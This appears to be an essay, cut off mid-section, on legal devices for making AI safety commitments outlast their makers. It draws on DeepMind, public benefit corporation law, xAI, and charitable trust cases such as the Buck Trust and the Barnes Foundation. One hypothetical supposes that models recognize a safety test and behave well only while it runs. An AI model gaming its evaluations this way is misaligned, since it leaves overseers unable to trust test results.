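# Binding Future Custodians: How AI Safety Commitments Can Outlast the Organizations That Make Them

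## What it takes to bind a later custodian

An AI safety commitment is an organization's promise about how it will develop or use artificial intelligence, such as a promise to build no weapons or to test each model for dangerous abilities before release. The people who make such a promise rarely stay in charge for as long as it needs to last. Founders leave or lose power to their board, investors sell their stakes, and sometimes a larger company buys the whole business. Someone else then holds the power to keep, change or drop the commitment. Whoever holds that power at a given time is the commitment's *custodian*, which may be a board of directors, a trustee, a copyright owner or a public agency. A *device* is any legal or institutional arrangement meant to hold a custodian to the commitment, from a clause in a sale contract to a court's supervision of a charity.

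DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, shows how the problem arises. When Google bought it in 2014, the sale agreement barred any military or intelligence use of its technology, according to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder who still heads the laboratory. In 2018 DeepMind publicly pledged to take no part in making or using lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's first AI principles also contained a weapons clause. Google later signed a deal with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, an employee, spent months opposing the deal and resigned over it, as he recounts in Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, written as turntrout, he adds that he drafted 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight mechanisms, that Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, and that the proposal sat with them until Google signed. *Demis Hassabis on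 the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the episode, describes the deal as allowing the government to use the models for essentially anything it wants, and calls the 2014 sale condition a cautionary tale.

Turner's account is one side's, and whether the deal breached the 2014 agreement depends on the agreement's wording and on whether anybody had amended it since. Even if it was a breach, the promise would have been hard to enforce. Once the sale closed, Google owned DeepMind, whose technology the promise concerned, and DeepMind could hardly sue its own parent. Any claim would presumably have had to come from the former shareholders, and the best known of them now worked for Google.

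### Capture, drift and justified revision

When a custodian abandons a commitment, an outsider sees only that the old words have gone. At least three different things may have happened.

*Capture* means that the custodian has come to serve its own interests, or an outside party's, instead of the purpose it was given. A board that drops an expensive safety test because its members hold stock options is captured, and so is one that drops it because its largest customer insists.

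*Drift* can happen without such a motive. A company shortens a test by a week to meet a launch date, then treats the shorter test as normal, then shortens it again. Each step looks reasonable compared with the last, and no one ever decides to give up the commitment. The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the word to AI companies and begins with their funding. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic was raising similarly large sums. People who are sincerely committed to a mission can still drift when each new round of funding depends on keeping pace with competitors.

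*Justified revision* is a change that serves a commitment's original purpose better than the old wording did. Suppose a developer promises to run a specific test for dangerous abilities before every release, and researchers later show that models can recognize the test and behave well only while it runs. A custodian who replaces the test is serving the promise's purpose, even though the published text changes as much as it would under capture.

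A small edit by OpenAI shows how hard the three are to tell apart. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* points out that in a tax filing released in November 2025, OpenAI's mission statement no longer included the word "safely". The essay connects the deletion with the company's growing focus on profit, which would make it capture or drift, but someone tidying a long sentence could have made the same edit. Because the wording fits either explanation, it helps more to know who gained from the change, what reasons the custodian gave at the time, and whether anyone without a stake in the outcome had agreed to it.

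The distinction matters because a device that works against one of these may do nothing about another, and a device strict enough to stop every change will also stop justified ones. A rule against conflicts of interest can stop a captured director from voting, but drift often involves no conflict of interest and no single decision that a plaintiff could challenge. Regular public reporting is more likely to work against drift, since it lets readers compare this year's practice with last year's.

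### The dead-hand objection

The simplest way to bind a successor would be a promise that nobody can ever change. The main argument against such a promise is an old one that lawyers call the "dead hand", a translation of *mortmain*, the medieval term for land that passed permanently to the church or another perpetual institution. The complaint was that people long dead controlled property whose present uses they could not have foreseen, and that nobody living could correct their decisions.

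The objection is especially strong for AI, where a rule can go out of date within a year or two. If the developer in the example above could not amend its promise, it would have to keep running a useless test and would have a legal excuse for running no others. A custodian with no lawful way to change a bad rule also has a strong reason to look for a way around it, perhaps by moving the work to a subsidiary that the rule does not cover. Once it has found a way, it can use the same method to avoid good rules.

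A serious objection to giving custodians an easy power of revision is that a commitment matters most when it is hardest to keep, and a custodian will nearly always be able to say then that circumstances have changed. A captured custodian could use that power to abandon the commitment. Charity law tries to meet both concerns by separating the purpose from the means and having a court decide. Under *cy pres*, a judge can redirect a gift to a similar purpose when the original one fails. Under *deviation*, a judge can change how a trust is run while keeping its purpose. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether a commitment may change than about who decides that it should.

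If permanent guardians make that decision, the same objection arises about living people. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticize OpenAI and Anthropic for raising money from profit-seeking investors and then letting self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up for the mission. They find only one earlier use of such "mission guardians", at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it. They judge that the guardians there harmed the investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

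McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, see more precedent. In parts of Europe, especially Denmark, nonprofit foundations own and run ordinary businesses under boards that choose their own successors and answer to no shareholders. Studies generally find that these businesses perform about as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. Evidence on their social performance is scarcer but leans the same way. McDonnell and Rozenshtein grant that the same insulation makes it hard to hold a board to account if it becomes incompetent, enriches itself or misunderstands its mission. Neither precedent fits an AI developer closely. The Danish record mostly concerns profit and survival, so it is weak evidence of whether a board would keep a safety promise that threatened the business, and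 Ben & Jerry's is a single company. Still, the disagreement shows that the choice of who guards a commitment needs as much scrutiny as its wording.

### Questions to ask of any commitment

Six questions bring out how firmly a commitment holds its custodian.

1. Who can amend it? A company can rewrite a policy on its own website in an afternoon. A charter usually changes only after a formal vote.
2. Who must consent? An outside party has a *consent right* if its refusal blocks the change. The right is worth little if the custodian appoints the person who holds it.
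3. Who can enforce it, and by when? A court will hear a claim only from someone with *standing*, the legal right to bring that claim, and it will turn away even a strong claim that arrives after the legal deadline.
4. What remedy follows a breach? A judge might order the custodian to undo the change, or award money, or find that the law provides nothing. Money paid to shareholders does not restore a safety test.
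5. Does any fallback operate without the custodian's cooperation? A *fallback clause* is a term, agreed in advance, that gives somebody else a right or an asset if the custodian breaks the commitment. It is much stronger if it takes effect by itself than if the custodian must first hand something over.
6. Who picks the next custodians? A promise can survive every attempt to amend it and still come to nothing if the people who apply it have stopped believing in it.

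The answers depend on one another. DeepMind's founders may have had an excellent clause, and Google may have needed someone's agreement to change it, but after the sale Google employed the people best placed to object.

### The legal forms

A *contract* binds the parties who sign it. They can change or cancel it whenever they all agree, and outsiders generally cannot sue over it unless the parties intended to give them that right.

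A *corporate charter* is the founding document a company files with a state. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, calls it the certificate of incorporation. The charter binds the directors, including those who took office long after the founders left. But directors and shareholders together can normally amend it, so a purpose in the charter lasts as long as enough of the owners want it there.

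In a *charitable trust*, trustees hold property for a public purpose under a court's supervision. They cannot change that purpose on their own. If they neglect it, the *attorney general*, the state official who enforces charitable purposes on the public's behalf, can take them to court.

Like a business, a *nonprofit corporation* has a charter and a board, but it has no shareholders and must put any surplus back into its work instead of paying it out to private individuals. Its board is typically self-perpetuating, meaning the current directors choose the next ones. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see a severe accountability problem in this, because shareholders in an ordinary company can vote and sue, which puts at least some limit on its board.

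A *purpose trust* serves a stated purpose, which need not be charitable, and has no named beneficiaries. Because there is no beneficiary to enforce the trust, the trust document or a statute must specify who can. A trust can also hold and vote shares in a company, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does with Class T stock, a special class that elects some of the company's directors.

A *public benefit corporation*, or PBC, is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business has been one since October 2025, so Delaware's rules for PBCs apply to both.

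### The Delaware public benefit corporation

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in its charter. The statute does not rank these interests, so directors may let profit outweigh the mission in a given decision, provided that they have weighed both, whereas a charity's directors must put the mission first. Not For Private Gain, an open letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring plans, pointed out that directors of the proposed PBC would have no primary duty to the charitable mission unless the company wrote one into its charter.

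The standard for judging the balance is lenient. A director meets it if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance at all has not acted in bad faith or disloyally under the rules on directors' liability. A charter can therefore excuse directors from paying damages for such a failure.

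Directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit is supposed to help, and those people cannot sue over how directors balance that benefit against other interests. Only stockholders can, and only if they own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, alone or together. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Stockholders in a private company worth $100 billion would therefore need $2 billion of stock to sue, but only $2 million if the same company listed its shares. They may also have little information, because the company only has to give them a statement on its progress towards the public benefit once every two years, and it need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require that.

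The owners can also end the arrangement, and since 2020 this has been easier. Until then, a PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding stock to remove or change its public benefit purpose, or to merge into a company that was not a PBC. An ordinary company needed the same two-thirds to become a PBC, according to the old section reproduced in Justia's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). A Delaware bill lowered both requirements to a majority of all outstanding shares, not just of the votes cast, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The bill passed the House by 40 votes to 1 and the Senate by 21 to none, according to Plural Policy's *HB 341* (2020), and the governor signed it on 16 July 2020.

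The reform was meant to attract more companies to the PBC form by making it easier to leave. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) explains that some companies had avoided the form for fear that investors would balk at limits on later sales or mergers. The reform also weakened minority protection. Under the old rule, stockholders with slightly more than a third of the shares could keep a company a PBC, and now they need half. A company can still set a higher vote in its own charter, but founders who had relied on the statute for their two-thirds rule lost it when the legislature changed the law, without any decision by the company.

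McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that benefit corporations, the broader category that includes PBCs, lack strong mechanisms to keep profit from taking priority. They argue that a company can use its public purpose as a pretext, and that stated purposes, directors' duties and disclosure together will do little to prevent this. Delaware's statute largely supports their conclusion, since stockholders elect the directors, can vote to remove the public purpose, and are the only ones who can sue over how directors balance competing interests. A company that wants stronger protection has to write it into its charter.

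### xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk's AI company xAI adopted a similar form under the law of a different state, Nevada. Peterson's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* reported that xAI had organized as a for-profit benefit corporation, following OpenAI and Anthropic in choosing an unusual structure. According to *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of the Future of Life Institute's safety index of AI companies, xAI incorporated in March 2023 as a standard for-profit company, became a benefit corporation that April, and ended that status in May 2024 by amending its charter again. It still described itself in court as a "Nevada benefit corporation" in November 2024, when it sued OpenAI, and again in May 2025, before the change became public.

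Nevada's rules are stricter on paper than Delaware's. The Nevada Legislature's *Benefit Corporations* chapter lets a company end its benefit corporation status only with two-thirds of the votes in every class or series of shares, including classes that otherwise have no vote, and a company's articles cannot override this. If xAI followed the statute, at least two-thirds of the votes in each class approved the change. A supermajority rule protects a purpose only if enough owners care about it to vote against abandoning it, and in a young private company the founder and a few chosen investors may hold nearly all the shares.

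The purpose itself gave an objector little basis for a challenge. xAI had committed only to having, on balance, a "material positive impact on society and the environment", which repeats the statute's general definition of public benefit and mentions neither AI nor safety. Members of the public also had no right to enforce it. Nevada allows a suit over a neglected purpose by the company, a director, a holder of 2% of a class of shares, a 5% owner of a parent company or anyone else whom the articles or bylaws authorize. It does not allow damages against the company for failing to create the benefit.

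Nevada requires a benefit corporation with a website to post its annual benefit reports there, while Delaware makes this optional. A missing report could have alerted outsiders, but they would have needed xAI's amended charter to tell whether the company had given up its benefit status or had just failed to post the report.

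## Charitable trusts in court: the Buck Trust and the Barnes Foundation

xAI's shareholders could vote away its public purpose without telling anyone outside the company. The trustees of a charitable trust cannot do that. If they want to change what the trust is for, they have to ask a judge, and other people may get a chance to argue against them. Two well-known requests of this kind ended in opposite ways. In 1986 a California judge refused to let a trust worth more than $400 million spend its money outside the county that its donor had named. In 2004 a Pennsylvania judge let a charity move its art collection to a new building in Philadelphia, although its founder had ordered that every painting stay exactly where it hung.

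### How a judge decides whether a purpose may change

Lawyers call the person who sets up a trust its *settlor*. Cy pres is short for a Norman-French phrase meaning "as near as possible". *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine* (Ryan, 2023) traces the idea to a Roman city that inherited money for yearly games in the donor's memory, though such games were then illegal. The jurist Modestinus thought it unjust to give the money back to the heirs, so he advised them to meet the city's leading men and find a lawful way to commemorate the donor.

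England later had two versions of cy pres. Judges used one to carry out a donor's intention as closely as they could, while the crown could use the other to redirect a gift without regard to what the donor wanted. Early American courts distrusted the doctrine, partly because they confused the two versions, and refused to apply it for decades. Ryan studied published American opinions up to 2019 and found that courts became more willing to use cy pres over time, especially for educational and medical trusts. They used it less when the trust document gave somebody else a claim to the property.

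*The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) quotes the traditional test from the Restatement (Second) of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law. Under this test, a judge works through four steps.

1. Identify the particular purpose for which the settlor gave the property.
2. Ask whether that purpose is, or has become, impossible, impracticable or illegal. If it is none of these, the request fails.
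3. Ask whether the settlor also had a more general wish to benefit charity. If she cared only about the one purpose, the trust ends and the property normally goes back to her or her heirs.
4. If she had the general wish, choose another purpose that falls within it.

Deviation, which leaves the trust's purpose unchanged, has a separate test. Under the same Restatement, a judge can release trustees from an instruction if following it is impossible or illegal, or if circumstances that the settlor neither knew of nor anticipated mean that following it would "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes. Goldman explains in *Just What the Doctor Ordered?* that trustees may even get permission to sell a charity's land and rebuild elsewhere against the settlor's express orders, unless keeping the institution on that land was an essential part of the settlor's purpose. Much therefore depends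 on whether a judge regards a term as part of the purpose or as a means to it.

The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute from 2000 that each state can enact with its own changes, loosened both tests.

| | Restatement (Second) of Trusts | Uniform Trust Code |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the purpose (cy pres) | The purpose is impossible, impracticable or illegal, and the settlor had a general charitable intention | Section 413: the purpose is unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful |
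| Changing the means (deviation) | Following the term is impossible or illegal, or would defeat or substantially impair the purposes because of unforeseen circumstances | Section 412(a): because of unforeseen circumstances, the change will further the purposes. Section 412(b): the existing administrative terms are impracticable or wasteful, or impair the trust's administration |

Lopez, in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, calls section 413 the most important revision of the cy pres power since the nineteenth century. It adds the word "wasteful" and removes the third step of the old test, which required trustees to show a general charitable intention. The Utah Code's *Cy pres* section, which enacts section 413, provides that the trust does not fail and the property does not go back to the settlor or the settlor's successors, so a judge can presume that intention. Under section 412(a), trustees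 no longer need to prove that an old term is damaging the trust, only that a change would help and that the settlor had not foreseen the circumstances behind it. Section 412(b) drops the requirement of unforeseen circumstances for administrative terms. Under section 412(a) the judge must still follow the settlor's probable intention as far as practicable, and Magallanes, in *Beyond Donor Intent*, argues that courts applying cy pres still rely on what the particular donor wanted.

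Section 413 also limits clauses that give the property to a private person if the charitable purpose fails. Under the uniform text, such a clause overrides the judge's power only during the trust's first 21 years, or if the property would return to a settlor who is still alive. The limit does not apply if the settlor names another charity as the fallback.

### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, a widow who lived in Marin County, north of San Francisco, died in 1975. Her will left most of her estate in trust for "care for the needy in Marin County" and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. She had signed five wills between 1961 and 1973, and all of them included the restriction to Marin. She chose the San Francisco Foundation, a charity serving five counties around the bay, to decide on the grants. Wells Fargo Bank and her friend and lawyer, John Elliott Cook, managed the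 investments.

The estate consisted largely of shares in Belridge Oil, a small company whose stock rarely traded. Augsburger, Chang and Meehan (1998), in *The San Francisco Foundation*, put the bequest at $7.6 million when she died. According to Dale, the tax authorities later accepted a value of about $11.7 million, or roughly $170 a share. In 1979 Shell bought the company for $3,665 a share, which made the trust's holding worth $253 million. By early 1987 the trust had about $450 million.

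The San Francisco Foundation accepted the money knowing of this growth, and was soon giving more in Marin, the richest of its five counties, than in the other four combined. In *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, its later account of the dispute, the foundation recalls tremendous pressure from community organizations elsewhere in the region. Its committee members had a conflict of loyalties, because they ran a charity for five counties but had promised one donor to favor a single county. No one has suggested that they stood to gain personally.

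The foundation's rules included a "variance power", common among community foundations, which allowed its distribution committee to change a donor's purpose without going to court if the vote was unanimous. In January 1984 four members voted for a change, two voted against and one abstained, so the foundation asked the court for cy pres. Cook testified that he had never known of the variance power and would not have recommended the foundation if he had.

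The petition asked for permission, after three years, to spend an unspecified part of the income in the other four counties. The foundation argued that the trust's size, Marin's wealth and the greater needs nearby made the limit "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient". It did not claim that spending the money in Marin was illegal or impossible, or that Marin had run out of needs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Legal Battle Intensifies Over Marin Charity Trust*, the foundation also argued that if Buck had known how much the trust would be worth, she would not have confined it to an affluent county.

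The foundation's own files made this hard to prove. In January 1983 its director, Martin Paley, wrote that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the trust's income and would probably do so for at least five more years. A consultant the foundation hired that year concluded that no level of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs. The foundation did not show the consultant's study to the attorney general.

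The foundation's legal theory caused further trouble at the trial, which opened in February 1986. To show that the Marin limit was inefficient, the foundation had to compare grants there with grants elsewhere. Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence about needs in other counties but admitted evidence about the Marin grants, so the foundation's staff testified to the shortcomings of programs they had previously praised. Marin's charities were furious, and more of them joined the effort to remove the foundation as trustee. The foundation's lawyers argued that the witnesses had called the grants effective, but less effective than grants elsewhere could have been. Paley himself later told Dale that the testimony was the most unfortunate part of the foundation's conduct at trial.

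After nearly six months the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned. In a settlement, most of the other parties promised not to pursue it or its staff for damages. Forty-six objectors, represented by a public-interest law firm, had not joined the settlement and still wanted the money spread more widely, so Thompson had to decide whether to allow that. He refused on August 15, 1986. Nobody seriously argued that helping people in Marin was illegal or impossible, and he held that "impracticable" did not mean less useful than the alternatives. He also found that Buck had wanted the money spent in Marin whatever the trust was worth.

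John Simon, a Yale professor who had advised the foundation, had questioned that reading of her wishes in an article published in February 1986, as the trial began. He argued that most foundations cover a wider area when they have more money. Since Buck had written her will with a gift of ordinary size in mind, he thought a judge should ask whether she would have wanted hers to be an exception. Cook, who had known her for decades and drafted her wills, maintained that she would have wanted the Marin limit at any size. His evidence was better than Simon's because it concerned Buck herself rather than what donors generally do. Simon's argument is stronger when nobody who knew the donor is left to testify.

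The case changed no law, though lawyers have often treated it as a landmark. Dale points out that the foundation's lawyers had always expected to need a higher court to broaden the meaning of "impracticable", and that no party appealed. It is also unclear whether the petition would have succeeded under the newer word "wasteful". A trust with far more income than its purpose can use might meet that test, but Paley's memorandum described the opposite.

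The court gave the trust to a new body, the Marin Community Foundation, which opened in January 1987. It also appointed a special master to help supervise the trust and invited proposals for a few large projects. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck’s $438-Million Fund*, Thompson was considering 21 proposals and was to choose those most likely to benefit "all humankind". This departed little from the will, which required the foundation to spend the money in Marin but did not confine the benefits to Marin's residents. A research center there could therefore help people anywhere.

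Enforcing the limit cost the trust more than $12 million in court-approved legal fees, including about $3.9 million for the lawyers who had tried to change it.

### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on paintings by Cézanne, Renoir, Matisse and other modern artists. In 1922 he set up the Barnes Foundation in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, as a school rather than a museum, with an endowment of $6 million. It is a nonprofit corporation that carries out a charitable trust. Barnes hung paintings from different periods beside one another, and among tools and other objects, to teach students to compare them. The trust's terms required that, after he and his wife died, all the paintings remain "in exactly the places they are". The trust could not add to the collection or put up new buildings, and five trustees were to run it.

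After Barnes died in 1951, the trustees went to court at least 20 times to loosen his terms, according to WHYY's *Barnes move leaves tangled legal legacy, lingering hard feelings*. By 2002 the endowment had run down, which Goldman attributes to Barnes's restrictions on investment and to decades of lawsuits. The trustees also blamed local zoning rules that limited the number of visitors. The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Lenfest Foundation and, in a smaller role, the Annenberg Foundation offered a rescue worth more than $150 million if the gallery moved to Philadelphia, the board grew from five members to fifteen and the trustees gained more freedom to run the foundation.

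The trustees asked for these changes in September 2002, and Judge Stanley Ott ruled on them in two stages. In January 2004 he approved the larger board, which he considered an administrative matter, but he refused to approve the move until the trustees showed that it was necessary and the "least drastic" change that would stabilize the foundation. He ordered them to work out whether they could raise at least $50 million by selling a country estate that Barnes had owned or art that did not hang in the gallery. Museums consider it unethical to sell art to pay running costs, but in the opinion quoted in Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood*, Ott wrote that such concerns "may have to yield to the donor's expressed wishes".

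Ott allowed the move in December 2004, after six more days of hearings. The trustees would recreate Barnes's rooms inside a larger building in Philadelphia, turn the old galleries into an archive and research center, and open the country estate to the public. A second decree let them hold fundraising events, set their own opening hours, show art that Barnes had never owned, and sell works that were not on the gallery's walls. Ott doubted that the fundraising targets were realistic. He also recalled that the foundation had recently insisted it would never try to move the gallery, and he wrote that "nothing could surprise us" about its future requests.

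Ott treated the move as a change in how the trustees pursued Barnes's mission rather than in the mission itself. Ralph Wellington, a lawyer at the foundation's law firm, told WHYY that deviation is meant to let a struggling trust keep its core purpose by amending other terms. The foundation's lawyers also argued that "exactly the places" meant the paintings' positions relative to one another, which a new building could preserve. Barnes himself had provided that if the trust became impossible to run, its assets should support a similar purpose at an existing institution in "Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, or its suburbs".

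Goldman lived near the new site and wanted the gallery to move there, but he criticized the legal reasoning. Pennsylvania had adopted the older test, under which trustees must show that the existing terms would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purpose. He thought its courts were in practice applying the looser standard of a newer Restatement, which requires only that a change would further the purpose. He also pointed out that the funders' condition created much of the necessity on which the legal case rested. If they had offered the same money without requiring a move, the trustees would probably never have asked for one, and a court would almost certainly have refused if they had.

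Robert Zaller, a persistent opponent of the move, wrote more harshly in *The Barnes Foundation rulings (Part 2)* that political, commercial and philanthropic interests had effectively taken charge of the foundation and that Ott had recognized he could not stop them. That would be capture, but the trustees were short of money and may instead have honestly decided to accept the only large offer they had. Another critic, Malaro, accused Ott of losing sight of the foundation's educational mission. A reply in The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out that Ott had quoted that mission on the first page of his January opinion, and that the trustees had not asked to create a large traditional museum. The reply answers the charge that Ott ignored the foundation's purpose, but it does not settle whether he defined that purpose too broadly.

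### How the Barnes challengers lost their chance

The state attorney general was supposed to test the trustees' case on the public's behalf. Michael Fisher, attorney general when they filed it, supported the move instead. Ott complained in January 2004 that the office had abdicated its responsibility. He said it "merely sat as second chair to counsel for The Foundation" and left the court to ask the questions about money. Yet Ott did not give anyone else the full rights of an opponent. He let a group of students submit arguments as friends of the court, without a right to appeal.

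One former student, Jay Raymond, had asked to join the case as a full party in October 2002, and Ott had refused the following February. Raymond waited until the final decision to appeal. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania threw out his appeal (*In Re Barnes Foundation*, 2005) without considering the move itself. Only parties can appeal a final decree, and someone who is refused party status has thirty days to challenge the refusal. Raymond had missed that deadline by nearly two years. No party appealed, so no higher court reviewed the reasons for the move.

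Later challengers had new arguments but still lacked standing. The Friends of the Barnes Foundation, a group opposed to the move, and the county's commissioners asked Ott to reconsider. Time reported that he dismissed both requests without ruling on their substance. An essay in Broad Street Review objected that the county had proposed a way to make the foundation solvent in Lower Merion at no cost to taxpayers. If that was right, the proposal was directly relevant to the "least drastic" test, but Ott never ruled on it.

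A 2009 documentary, *The Art of the Steal*, then drew attention to money that the state legislature had set aside in 2002 for Lincoln University. The trustees had needed the university's cooperation because Barnes had given it a prominent role in running the foundation. According to Art Law Report (2011), the film implied that the money had bought the university's agreement. Opponents relied on the film to try again in court, and Ott refused in October 2011. One of them, Richard Feudale, appealed. By the time the appeal court ruled in 2013, the paintings had been in Philadelphia for a year. According to a case summary by Midpage, the court agreed that Feudale had no interest in the trust distinct from the general public's, but it cancelled an order that he pay the foundation $15,000 in legal fees.

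In July 2023 the court loosened the terms further, allowing the foundation to lend paintings to other institutions and to move them temporarily within its own building, provided each returned to its old place afterwards, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donor Intent Watch* objected that as many as 20 could be away at once, so visitors on any given day would not see the arrangement Barnes had designed. The Center for Art Law (2023) noted that the court justified the policy by the same broad purpose, promoting education and art appreciation. Feudale sought standing again and failed, and the state's highest court declined to hear him in March 2024.

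This sequence resembles drift under court supervision. In 2004, the promise to rehang every painting in its old position helped justify the move. Nineteen years later, the trustees obtained an exception to that arrangement too. A judge approved each step, but no opponent with the right to appeal took part in either decision.

### Why one restriction held

Both donors named a place, but Thompson treated Buck's as part of the gift's purpose, while Ott treated Barnes's as a means to the purpose. Clarity doesn't explain the difference, since Barnes left much more detailed instructions than Buck did, and the clause stating his foundation's purpose itself placed the gallery "in the Township of Lower Merion". There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, because money spent in another county mostly helps other people, whereas a student can study the same Cézanne a few miles away.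 But a judge has room to choose, so someone who wants a term to last would do well to state that it is part of the purpose and explain why.

Solvency mattered more, because the Buck trustees had enough money to do everything the will required, while the Barnes trustees could argue that obeying the donor's terms would ruin the charity. Any custodian that can no longer afford its commitment can make the same argument, which gives considerable power to whoever can supply the money. A nonprofit AI developer that needs billions of dollars from outside investors is closer to the Barnes Foundation's position than to the Buck Trust's. Ott's order to price the alternatives was a sensible safeguard, but it relied on the trustees for figures on options they did not want.

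The two cases differed most in their opposition. Marin County, a council of local charities, the attorney general and both of the trust's investment trustees opposed the San Francisco Foundation, and all had the right to take part in the case. Buck had in effect split the custodian's job, so Cook already held an office from which to object. The attorney general's support was less dependable than it looks in hindsight. The attorney general's office had earlier suggested that Marin might reach a point of charitable "saturation", and Dale reports that most observers thought the office had changed sides.

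Fisher's record in Pennsylvania shows how much depends on one official. In 2002 the trustees of the charity that funds the Milton Hershey School, a boarding school for children in need, tried to sell the Hershey chocolate company, which the charity controlled. Fisher argued in court that a sale would harm the surrounding community, and won an order stopping it. The trustees gave up in September, the same month the Barnes trustees filed their petition. Fisher was running for governor, and the sale was very unpopular in the town of Hershey. The sale would not have changed the school's purpose, so he was defending local jobs at least as much as the charity. In 2006, in another dispute about the school, the state's Supreme Court held that private parties generally lack standing to enforce charitable trusts, which leaves such decisions largely to the attorney general.

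The two courts also made different choices about the next custodians. Ott let the Barnes board triple in size, as the funders had required, and this larger board unanimously adopted the 2023 loan policy. Thompson's court gave control of the Buck Trust to people whose only responsibility was Marin, but that has since changed. Marin Community Foundation's *Our History* describes an institution with more than 850 charitable funds and about $3 billion, of which the Buck Trust is roughly a third. The foundation now also makes grants nationally and abroad. A separate board used to have sole responsibility for the trust, but in 2023 its last three members joined the board that oversees the whole foundation. The Marin limit still binds them, but they are now also responsible for money that other donors gave for other places, as the San Francisco Foundation's committee was in 1984.

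## Nonprofits that sell or convert: Queen of Angels, Blue Cross of California and .org

The Buck and Barnes trustees needed a judge's permission because a donor's trust bound the property they managed. Many large American charities are nonprofit corporations rather than trusts, and their boards can usually change the purposes in the charter by their own vote. Katz quotes draft rules from the American Law Institute under which any charity except a charitable trust may adopt a different charitable purpose by amending its articles of incorporation.

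For a nonprofit corporation, the dispute is therefore usually about the assets it already holds. Suppose a nonprofit raises $100 million to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and its board then amends the charter to change the purpose to teaching schools to use AI. The board can spend new donations on the new purpose. Under the Institute's draft, it can also spend the original $100 million that way, except for gifts whose donors attached conditions, though California's courts have been stricter.

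### Queen of Angels Hospital

Queen of Angels was a nonprofit hospital in Los Angeles, founded in 1927 and staffed partly by Franciscan sisters. By 1970 it was in financial difficulty. As the California Court of Appeal recounts in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), the board leased the hospital to a private operator for 25 years, with options for another 20. The operator guaranteed rent of $800,000 a year for the first two years and $1 million a year after that. The corporation kept its outpatient clinic and planned to use much of the rent to open free clinics in poor parts of the city.

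The board also unanimously accepted a $16 million claim from the sisters' order for its members' past work. It settled the claim by promising the order $200 a month for every sister over 70, including those who had never worked at the hospital. The pensions would have cost about $310,000 in the first year, nearly two-fifths of the guaranteed rent.

The hospital and the order asked a court to declare these arrangements valid, and the attorney general opposed them. The trial judge approved the lease but not the pensions. The Court of Appeal ruled against both arrangements in January 1977, nearly six years after the lease began.

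On the lease, the court started with the corporation's articles. The corporation's name described a hospital, and its listed purposes all related to running one, with no reference to clinics. It had run a hospital continuously for 44 years and had described itself as a hospital to the tax authorities and when asking the public for donations. The court concluded that the corporation held its assets in trust primarily for operating a hospital. In California, a charity's declared purposes create this kind of trust even if donors attach no conditions to their gifts.

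The judges were willing to assume that free clinics were a desirable use of the money, but held that this was irrelevant. They relied on an earlier decision by the state's highest court about a college of osteopathy, a branch of medicine with its own schools. The college's trustees had deleted the word "osteopathic" and turned the college into a conventional medical school. Nobody claimed that conventional medicine was less worthy, but the court held that the change, if the facts were as alleged, was a breach of trust that a judge could stop. A California board therefore cannot put its existing assets to a new use just by rewriting its purposes.

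Queen of Angels could "maintain a hospital and retain control over its assets", or it could give up the hospital and lose them. Since 1946 a fallback clause in its articles had prevented the board from abandoning the mission and keeping the money. The clause named three other hospitals and then the Archbishop of Los Angeles, in that order, to receive the property instead.

The ruling only forbade the corporation to stop performing its main purpose. The judges accepted that it could spend some of its assets and income on things other than the hospital, as it had done for decades. The case would have been harder if the board had kept a small hospital open while moving most of the money into clinics, which is how organizations usually drift from their purpose. The result also depended on the articles of incorporation being specific. If they had defined the corporation's purpose as providing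 medical care to the poor of Los Angeles, the clinics would have fit that purpose.

A rule against conflicts of interest would not have stopped the lease. The lawyer who first suggested the lease was also a director. He negotiated its terms and stood to share a commission of 3% of the rent for five years and 2% after that. The court called his combination of roles "legal and professional dynamite" but upheld the fee because he appeared to have made the proper disclosures.

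### Delaware gives boards more room

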